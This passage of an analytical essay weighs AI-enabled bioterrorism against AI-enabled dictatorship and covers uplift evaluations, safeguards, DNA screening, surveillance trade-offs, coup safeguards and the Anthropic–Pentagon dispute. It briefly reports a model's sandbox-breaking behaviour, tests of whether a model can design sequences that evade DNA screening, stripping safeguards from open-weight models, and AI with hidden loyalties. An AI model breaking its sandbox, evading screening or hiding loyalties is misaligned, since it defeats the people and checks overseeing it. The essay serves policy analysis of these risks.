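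Biologists who tried to misuse the model in tests gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. When Anthropic's research fellows tried to design something more dangerous, evaluators judged their plans only marginally feasible.

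The model did much better at helping people move between specialisms. In a defensive exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Judges could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. A group with one capable biologist might therefore need fewer colleagues, though the exercise produced only written plans.

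Anthropic had been less confident about a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model did not meet the higher threshold. In November, it decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet that threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but asks what result would have changed it. He doubts that Anthropic's method would warn of a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic also has a reason to judge borderline cases leniently because it sells the model, and outsiders cannot repeat most of these tests.

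Some company trials measure a new model's uplift over an existing model rather than over working without AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model with the already available Kimi K3. Each participant had five hours to write a plan using one of the models. Beam gave less help in this small sample, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection used the result to judge how much risk releasing Beam would add. This comparison is sensible for one company, but if every developer checks only whether its model is more dangerous than the last one released, the total risk can grow through many small increases.

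The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, found that AI can "lower existing expertise barriers" by combining scattered information and tailoring advice, as quoted by ASIS International. But it also found substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real risk, because such weapons are hard to make in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

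### How much protection does practical difficulty give?

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that helping with part of the work changes little, because an attacker has to succeed at every step. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50 percent chance of working, the whole project has less than a 1 percent chance. Olvera thinks AI helps mainly with research and planning, while most of the remaining work depends on equipment and years of practice.

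By the same arithmetic, even partial help could matter. If AI raised the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent on just three of the seven steps, the overall chance would rise from 0.8 to 4.6 percent, a nearly sixfold increase, though most attempts would still fail. Attackers can also repeat a failed step if they have time and materials and nobody catches them. And success at one step makes success at the next more likely, because the same skills help with both.

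The difficulty of the practical work is therefore a strong reason to expect most novices to fail with AI like that of 2026. It protects much less against a trained group that can keep trying. It would also protect less if automated laboratories could reliably carry out instructions, since attackers would no longer need practical skill. But the operators of those laboratories would have a good opportunity to notice and refuse dangerous work.

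### How many people would want to try?

Successful biological attacks are extremely rare. David Manheim, who founded an organisation that studies long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism of any kind. He answers that most people don't want to commit it, and that the few who do seldom have the necessary knowledge and resources.

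Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that violent people may not choose to do what AI makes possible. A disease could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many killers. Preparing it would also take more patience than most disturbed people have. He replies that some terrorists are patient, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, and that the motive to kill as many people as possible only has to arise once.

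He is right that a single attacker could be enough, but that attacker would still have to succeed. Many organised terrorists also have a reason to avoid contagious weapons, because a group that wants to govern a country or win over its people would gain nothing from a disease that killed its own supporters. Such a weapon would appeal more to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which expected the world to end, but groups like that are much rarer than groups with political aims.

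There is some evidence that people are willing to explore using AI to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the broadcaster WDBO, unnamed users sought help with research that could have led to biological weapons, including one request about making a virus more harmful. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such requests are, and asking a chatbot is far easier than carrying out an attack.

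### Can safeguards on AI models stop them?

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous material. Anthropic went further in 2026 by releasing Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. In November, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks and passed them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations could apply for access to a less restricted version.

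Such safeguards make attacks harder, but only if companies run them properly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months after Anthropic introduced its classifiers, they did not cover its contractors' conversations. The public did not have this unfiltered access, but the lapse occurred at a company that considers biology the most dangerous area of misuse.

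Classifiers also account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models, according to Amodei, who worries that companies could drop them to save money. An attacker could avoid classifiers by downloading an open-weight model and removing its restrictions. Open-weight models lag the best public ones by only a few months, so safeguards on closed models may do more to delay access to a dangerous ability than to prevent it.

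### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen would still have to make it. Companies sell custom DNA and RNA, and some compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks could stop an attacker however good their AI was. But Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of a virus that had once caused a pandemic.

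The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking the American government to make DNA screening compulsory. The White House issued a narrower policy on 5 November. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that a government agency has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, which may run only jobs that verified software has approved. It takes full effect in October 2027.

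NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praises these rules but points out that they do not apply to private buyers. This is a serious gap, because terrorists are unlikely to rely on federal research grants. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier, and bills that would do so have support from both parties.

Even a complete American law on DNA screening would leave the problem of foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and recommends that the American and Chinese governments discuss screening in their talks. Neither government has much reason to oppose it. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to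 follow them to sell in the United States. Suppliers that don't need American customers could still ignore the rules.

AI might also help attackers get past the screening. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could produce designs that would pass a screening check and still work. The model met all the test's criteria for one of ten targets, and Anthropic concluded that the model could evade some checks, but not reliably. Anthropic also doubted that passing the test meant a design would work in reality. Screening still seems worthwhile, but its operators will have to keep improving it.

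### Could defences limit an outbreak?

If an attack succeeded, early detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and rapid vaccines could reduce the number of deaths. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Its researchers will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will try to prevent AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

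Amodei expects defenders to remain at a disadvantage. A disease spreads by itself, while governments have to organise testing, vaccination and treatment for millions of people. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, someone would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Some defences avoid this problem because they work before anyone identifies the disease. Better ventilation, for example, can reduce the spread of many airborne infections, including new ones.

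RAND warns that no single safeguard will be enough and recommends several layers. If safeguards on AI models, DNA screening and police work each independently stopped half of all attackers, only one in eight would get through. In practice the layers would not be independent, since a careful attacker might use an open-weight model, buy DNA from a supplier that does no screening and avoid attracting the police. Closer surveillance might catch some of these attackers, but it would also create political dangers.

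### Could a terrorist group hold power?

Killing people does not give a terrorist group control over the survivors. To rule, it would need enough computing power to run a state with AI, territory it could defend, or a threat frightening enough to make others obey.

Computing power is the least likely of these to come first. A group can't hide a large datacentre, which uses a great deal of electricity and needs a steady supply of parts. If it rented chips, their owner could switch them off. Stealing an advanced model would not give the group computing power or factories for an army of robots.

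The jihadist group Islamic State shows how hard it is for terrorists to hold territory. It declared a caliphate in June 2014 and at its height ruled millions of people across large parts of Iraq and Syria. It collected taxes, sold oil and attracted tens of thousands of foreign fighters. But its government had buildings, roads and front lines that its enemies could attack. Local forces supported by an American-led coalition took Mosul and Raqqa in 2017 and the group's last Syrian village in March 2019. The group survived as an underground network, which was harder to destroy but governed very little.

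Better AI would probably not have saved the caliphate if its enemies had had it too, because they had more money, aircraft and computing power. Cheap defensive drones might have made its cities harder to retake, but the coalition could also have used drones in place of soldiers, making a long campaign easier to sustain.

Other armed groups have overthrown national governments. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 after fighting for almost 20 years. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which the United States then classed as a terrorist organisation, led the offensive that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024. Both won when foreign powers were no longer willing or able to prop up the government they were fighting, and neither needed advanced AI. Terrorists can therefore become rulers, but they then face the same rivals, rebellions and succession problems as any other regime, usually with fewer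 resources than an established autocracy.

#### Ruling by threat

A group with a destructive enough weapon might try to rule by blackmail. It would have to prove that it had the weapon without revealing where it was, and convince governments that obeying would keep them safe. It might win money or the release of prisoners, but governing requires thousands of everyday decisions and people to enforce them. Meanwhile, every threatened government would be looking for the group. If it had a 10 percent chance of being found each year, it would have about a 35 percent chance of staying hidden for 10 years and a 0.5 percent chance of staying hidden for 50.

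The threat would be more useful to a group that already held territory and wanted only to be left alone. North Korea's nuclear weapons help protect its government in this way. A future caliphate with a contagious weapon might deter an invasion, especially if it had vaccinated its own people. This seems the most plausible way for terrorists to gain lasting power, but the group would first have to develop the weapon while its neighbours were trying to destroy it. Deterring an invasion would also not give it control of the rest of the world.

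### Would the damage be permanent?

Terrorists would not need lasting power to do lasting damage, but mass killing alone would not be enough. An attack that killed ten million people would be an immense tragedy, but it would reduce the world's population by just over 0.1 percent, and humanity would almost certainly survive.

Damage from cyberattacks would be easier to repair than damage from some other attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. Terrorists with such a tool could cut off electricity or disrupt hospitals, but engineers can usually restore a damaged network if enough of them survive. Amodei thinks that cyberattacks are much less likely than biological ones to kill on a huge scale, and that defenders have a better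 chance of keeping up with them.

Extinction would be far harder to cause. A disease would have to reach isolated communities, islands and people who had shut themselves away, and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. It would also have to overcome natural differences in resistance. Terrorists might release several diseases at once, but each would be another difficult project. Past outbreaks are only partly reassuring, because nobody designed them to kill everyone.

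In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned of a more extreme possibility, a synthetic organism so unlike existing life that natural enzymes might be unable to break it down. Amodei writes that in the worst case it could crowd out all other life on Earth. The scientists thought researchers could plausibly make one within one to a few decades, though it is very uncertain whether it can be made and what it would do. Amodei thinks AI could shorten that time, but the AI would have to be far more capable than any that existed when he wrote. The danger would be greatest if attackers got such AI before governments had used it to prepare a defence.

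#### Recovery from collapse

A disaster that left survivors would be irreversible only if they could never rebuild. In *The Precipice*, Ord points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending European civilisation. He also notes that people developed farming and cities independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could do so again.

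MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Even if 99 percent of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as lived on Earth 3,000 years ago. They would have advantages their ancestors lacked, including domesticated crops, libraries, tools and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible. A disease would also leave buildings and machines standing, unlike a nuclear war. MacAskill worries more about energy, because people have already burned much of the easiest coal to reach, and survivors might find it hard to industrialise again without it.

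These arguments make recovery likely but not certain. No past collapse affected the whole world at once, and no past society depended on supply chains as long as today's. Survivors might also face a second disaster, such as a war or another release of the same weapon, before recovering from the first. In 2020 Ord estimated a chance of about one in 30 that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. His estimate includes accidents and weapons made by states, so the risk from terrorists alone would be lower.

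Recovery could also be very slow. If 80 million survivors increased by 1 percent a year, it would take them about 460 years to reach eight billion again. At half that rate, it would take more than 900. They might rebuild a modern economy long before then, since a society doesn't need eight billion people to have electricity and vaccines. But an attack on that scale could still do near-permanent damage, lasting for centuries, even if nobody ever ruled the survivors.

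## How defences against terrorism and dictatorship can work against each other

A government that watched everyone closely enough to stop any terrorist could also find anyone who opposed it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether some future invention might make such a government necessary for survival.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that, by default, devastates the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity doesn't seem to have drawn one yet, but nobody knows what is left in the urn, and people can't easily undo an invention.

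The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

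- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few of them, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

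To show how small groups could destroy civilisation, Bostrom imagines that scientists in the 1930s or 1940s had discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons. The real Manhattan Project cost over $20 billion in 2023 money, but nobody could have known beforehand that a bomb would be so hard to build. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 to buy as electricity. The energy is cheap, but the materials are hard to make, and that difficulty protects the world.

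Ordinary policing could not cope if nuclear weapons were easy to make. If 1,000 people a year each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 percent of them, the rest would still destroy ten cities a year. The threat of punishment would not deter people willing to die. Governments would have to stop almost every attacker in advance, so Bostrom thinks a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing. It would also require much stronger global governance, because some technologies that could devastate civilisation might tempt states themselves, and no national police force can stop its own government.

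#### What critics get wrong

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everybody wears a monitoring device and officials watch for dangerous behaviour. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He calls protection against many possible disasters a considerable reason for surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he also discusses the dangers of both. He does not say that he wants to build a panopticon, or that even a small chance of a black ball would justify one, though some critics have concluded that he holds these views.

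In his summary for policymakers, Bostrom writes that a general ability to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions would require constant worldwide surveillance. In some scenarios, the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention appeared. Bostrom is describing what safety would require, though a hurried reader could easily think he is saying the surveillance would be worth it.

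Another common objection is that vaccines or protective equipment might stop an engineered disease without any surveillance. That may well be true of many diseases, but if such defences worked well enough, the disease would not be a black ball. The objection is therefore a reason to think the world is less vulnerable, but it doesn't show how a vulnerable world could survive.

### Exchanging one catastrophe for another

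Caplan fears world government because it would remove the foreign rivals that helped to end past totalitarian regimes. He warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could be used to justify creating a world government. Bostrom's remedies would give a dictator a way to find every opponent and an authority with no outside rivals, both of which earlier dictators lacked.

A rough inequality shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability of a black ball, s the share of the resulting disasters that worldwide surveillance would prevent, and t the amount by which it would raise the probability of permanent dictatorship. If such a dictatorship would be k times as bad as the disaster, surveillance is worthwhile only if:

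p × s > k × t

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 10 percent and surveillance would cut that risk by 80 percent, or 8 percentage points. If surveillance also raises the risk of permanent dictatorship by 4 points, it is worthwhile only if the dictatorship would be less than twice as bad as the disaster. These numbers are invented, but the dictatorship could plausibly be much more than twice as bad. A disaster that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave about seven billion people, who could probably rebuild, while a permanent dictatorship would by definition allow no recovery. The comparison changes if the disaster could cause extinction, which would also allow no recovery.

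Surveillance could also last only until better defences were ready. This would reduce the danger if the government then gave up its powers. But a regime can use temporary control to secure longer control, and one that could detect every terrorist could easily detect people who campaigned to end the surveillance. Harsh surveillance might also increase the number of people who wanted to destroy everything.

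Caplan's warning is therefore a strong argument against building a world surveillance state as a precaution. The argument is much weaker if somebody has already invented a technology that thousands of people could use to destroy society, because an open society would not last long under that threat.

### Protecting an open society

Defenders of open societies argue that a government powerful enough to steer technology would often steer it badly. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, for example, but nearly every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group. If many people make their own decisions about technology, competition limits the damage from each mistake. Some conclude that inventing faster is safest, because protective inventions will arrive along with dangerous ones.

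A defence invented at the same time as a weapon can still come too late, because it takes time to deploy. An attacker needs to use the weapon only once, while defenders may have to protect everyone. If a new disease and its vaccine were invented on the same day, the disease could spread before most people were vaccinated.

Bostrom's alternative is "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would support better monitoring of disease outbreaks but would want researchers to think carefully before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. Many protective technologies also give a ruler no new power. Cleaning indoor air, for example, reduces the spread of disease without monitoring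 anyone.

Such defences are hard to fund. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. He suggests considering a tax on the harm AI causes, including harm from models that companies release openly. But he notes that these models may also do a lot of good, and that future harm is hard to price.

#### Surveillance that cannot be abused

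For most of his life, Nielsen assumed that science was good overall and that society needed to restrict only its obviously harmful uses. He now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that this will always be true. To show how a danger could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Fire would be almost unknown there until somebody learned enough chemistry to start a fire that could spread across the planet.

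Nielsen wants to protect against such discoveries while keeping most of the benefits of a liberal society, and he sketches "provably beneficial surveillance" as an idea for doing so. Screening orders for synthetic DNA suggests how a limited version might work. Cryptography can let a supplier compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the customer's design or the list. The supplier would learn only whether there was a match, and outside experts could inspect the software to confirm this.

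Such a proof would show what the software does with a list, but not who decides what goes on it. A government has little political use for a list of viruses, but software that privately searched people's messages for terrorist plots could search just as privately for jokes about the president. Inspectors would also need to check that the machines were running the software they had approved, and skilled programmers can make that very hard. The idea is most promising for activities that leave a specific physical trace, such as ordering DNA, and least promising for judging people's intentions.

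### Who should have access to the most capable AI?

Governments and companies face the same conflict when they decide who can use advanced AI. Wide access gives terrorists better tools, but restricting access to prevent this leaves a few powerful people in control of the technology and makes it easier for one ruler to monopolise it.

| Policy | Effect on terrorists | Effect on would-be rulers |
|---|---|---|
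| Open weights | They can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. | Nobody has a monopoly on the model, but whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies. |
| Staged access | Defenders get time to prepare before terrorists can use the model. | The developer and its chosen partners have the best AI to themselves for a while. |
| Several competing suppliers | They can look for the supplier with the weakest safeguards. | An army can avoid depending on one company, but a plotter can also choose the most obliging one. |
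| One state-run project | They have fewer places to steal from or deceive. | Whoever controls the project may control all the most advanced AI. |

Publishing a model's weights protects better against a company's monopoly than against a dictator. A terrorist group might need only one copy of the model, whereas citizens resisting a government would need computing power to match the state's, which publication does not give them. Publication does let journalists, universities and foreign governments find out what AI can do, which makes it harder for plotters to keep a new ability secret.

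Staged access can help guard against both terrorism and dictatorship if the early users are varied. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The company briefed senior American officials before anyone outside Anthropic could use the model, and later gave government partners access. Staging access this way let defenders start repairing software early, but it also gave one government a powerful tool before most of the public could examine it.

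The faster AI improves, the shorter such a head start can safely be. Suppose a society is willing to let insiders have AI twice as capable as everybody else's. Developers could delay release by a year if capability doubled every year, by three and a half months at the fastest measured rate, and by only one month if a strong feedback loop made capability double every month. Defenders might not work any faster. The new American rules on DNA screening, for example, take almost a year to come fully into force. Faster progress therefore makes it harder to defend against both dangers at once.

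Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) advises governments not to centralise AI development in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Terrorism could be such a risk if developers kept failing to secure dangerous models. But a government could instead keep the companies separate and require them all to meet the same security standards. That would give much of the protection against theft without putting every advanced model under one person's command.

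### Safeguards against coups

Forethought proposes that developers and governments write rules for the legitimate use of AI, enforce them technically and divide power over AI among several groups. The rules would cover government contracts and the models' own behaviour and would, for example, forbid governments from using AI for partisan purposes. Independent teams would test whether models followed the rules, and auditors would look for hidden loyalties by examining the models, their training data and their training code.

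Some of these measures also help against terrorists. Good security can stop a criminal from stealing a model that has no safeguards, and it can stop a chief executive from secretly using one. Stopping the chief executive is harder, and Forethought wants security that works even against senior executives.

Shared access creates more of a conflict. Forethought wants developers to share their models' abilities with several independent groups, so that nobody can use them alone. But each extra group could leak a model or misuse it. Suppose each group has a 1 percent chance a year of a serious leak, and a 50 percent chance of keeping quiet if it learns of a plot to seize power. If the groups act independently, the risks are:

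| Groups with full access | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that all of them keep quiet about a plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 | 3 percent | 12.5 percent |
| 5 | 5 percent | 3 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 50 | 39 percent | almost none |

On these assumptions, most of the protection against a coup comes from the first few groups, while the risk of a leak keeps rising with each group added. Sharing with a small number of independent groups may therefore be better than either secrecy or general release. The groups would have to be truly independent, because five agencies whose heads all answer to the same president might all keep quiet. Auditors could also study a dangerous model on the developer's premises without taking a copy, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

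A leader who wanted power could try to abolish these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this, but replies that no single person can remove some of them, such as technically enforced contract terms or government oversight. Safeguards may also prevent the opportunity that would have tempted a leader to seize power. This second argument is more convincing for ambitious people who have not planned a coup than for a president who already controls the legislature and the courts.

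### Keeping AI from autocracies

Amodei proposes to weaken dictatorships by refusing to sell the Chinese Communist Party advanced chips, chip-making equipment or datacentres. He calls chips and chip-making equipment the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI. He expects such AI within the few years China needs to catch up in making chips, so he thinks a temporary obstacle could have a lasting effect.

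Supporters of chip sales argue that America benefits if the rest of the world builds on its technology. Amodei compares this to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that an American company made the casings. The comparison holds only if the chips' military and political uses outweigh their ordinary ones, which is the point in dispute. That claim is easier to defend for huge datacentres than for small purchases by hospitals or universities.

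Export controls do little against terrorists, who can rent chips or use smaller models. The controls also have not kept the best Chinese models more than a few months behind the world's leading ones. But they could limit how many copies of a model China can run, which matters a great deal for surveillance or for directing an army of drones.

#### Arming democracies within limits

Amodei also wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home completely illegitimate, but existing law might not prevent them. He suggests that the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could then work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional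 amendment.

He does not want to ban fully autonomous weapons or AI for military strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to help oversee such weapons, because so few people could operate a drone army. Internationally, he wants the worst uses of AI for repression to become taboo and, in some cases, to count as crimes against humanity.

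These limits would be hard to maintain in an emergency. Mass surveillance is most tempting after a terrorist attack, and a government could honestly argue that it would save lives. If the limits were already law, the government would at least have to argue publicly for changing them.

#### The case against racing

Trying to outpace autocracies could create some of the dangers it is meant to prevent. Forethought warns that military competition could lead governments to deploy autonomous weapons before they have adequate safeguards. A government that believes it is months from defeat can easily dismiss an auditor who asks for more time, and it can use the threat to justify secrecy and central control.

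A larger American lead would also make an American coup more dangerous. Forethought argues that a successful coup in the leading AI country could eventually let the plotters control the rest of the world. If foreign rivals were weak, nobody outside the country could reverse the coup. A policy of achieving American dominance therefore relies heavily on the United States remaining a democracy.

Rivalry with China also makes it harder to defend against terrorists. Effective DNA screening requires China's cooperation, but officials who expect the other side to use AI to undermine them will be slower to share information about biological threats. Rivalry could also provoke a pre-emptive attack by the country that is falling behind.

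Amodei replies that democracies have to match and surpass autocracies militarily, because there is no other way to respond to the threat. One country's restraint would not make its rivals stop, and a world led by an established dictatorship would start without the safeguards that democracies have. Denying chips to a rival also differs from racing, because it can lengthen a lead without anyone building weapons faster, and the leading country can use the extra time to test its systems.

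But the side in the lead has to choose to use its time that way, and a lead of a few months does not give it much time. The disagreement is partly about whether rivals would accept verifiable limits and partly about whether democratic institutions would survive the race. Export controls combined with strict limits at home and continued talks on shared dangers seem safer than an unrestricted race or one side stopping on its own.

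### Who sets the limits? Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tested whether a company could hold its own government to such limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

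On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and exclude it from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

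#### The two sides' arguments

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for restricting the use of AI in mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He called this surveillance incompatible with democratic values, although he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought existing AI was too unreliable to run them, though he accepted that they might prove critical for defence.

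The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either. DW reported that its spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the military did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in the matter. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter its model during a war, and later said that Anthropic had wanted officials to phone it for permission whenever they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more moderate case for the government, arguing that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

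Each side was worried about a real danger. A government that can use AI for anything it considers lawful could turn it on its own citizens, especially where the law is out of date. But an unelected company that can decide what an army's AI will do also has great power. An AI secretly loyal to the company's leader would be a much worse version of what the Pentagon said it feared. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, so the Pentagon could reject them and buy from someone else.

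#### The rulings so far

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The evidence also undermined the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. The company could not see, change or switch off Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were very close to an agreement. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

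On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a case about a designation under another law. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority thought training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough, even without a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future model would refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's opinions.

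Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats. National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could cover ordinary business practices, such as updating software remotely or cutting off customers who don't pay.

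The two rulings can stand together because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018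 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

If the appeals ruling stands, it could weaken one of the main safeguards Forethought proposes, which is for developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup. A government could treat a developer as a supply chain risk for training its models to refuse orders, and a president planning a coup would be unlikely to describe the orders as illegal. Companies that depend on government contracts would have a reason to leave such refusals out.

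Neither court decided what the military may do with AI. Anthropic's contract could not settle that either, since it bound the Pentagon only while the Pentagon wanted Claude, and OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic. A law passed by Congress would apply whichever supplier the government used. It would also address the Pentagon's complaint, because elected legislators would set the limits.

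## How likely permanent rule is and how much its permanence matters

Whether stopping terrorists would justify a surveillance state depends on how likely permanent dictatorship is and how much worse it would be than a temporary one. Several people have estimated the likelihood, but they were estimating different things.

### What the published estimates measure

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, a figure he repeated on Econlib. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at 0.3 percent. An earlier version of its profile put the chance of a regime that lasts forever at about 1 in 30,000. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (80,000 Hours, 2024) gives the chance as "much less than 1%".

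David Althaus, who has written about the dangers of malevolent leaders, thought 1 in 30,000 was too low. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, he suggests a probability of perhaps more than 1 percent for a related but different outcome, in which a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls part of humanity's future.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent over 30 years. Based on existing political trends alone, without AI, he would put the risk of a coup at about 2 percent.

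| Who | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 5 percent | A world totalitarian government arises within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, earlier profile | About 1 in 30,000 | A totalitarian state uses AI to rule for ever |
| 80,000 Hours, later profile | 0.3 percent | Someone successfully entrenches their rule, over roughly the next century |
| Althaus | Perhaps over 1 percent | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant share of the future and causes vast suffering indefinitely |
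| Davidson | About 10 percent | An AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years |
| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | At least 20 percent | A society could remain stable for a trillion years |
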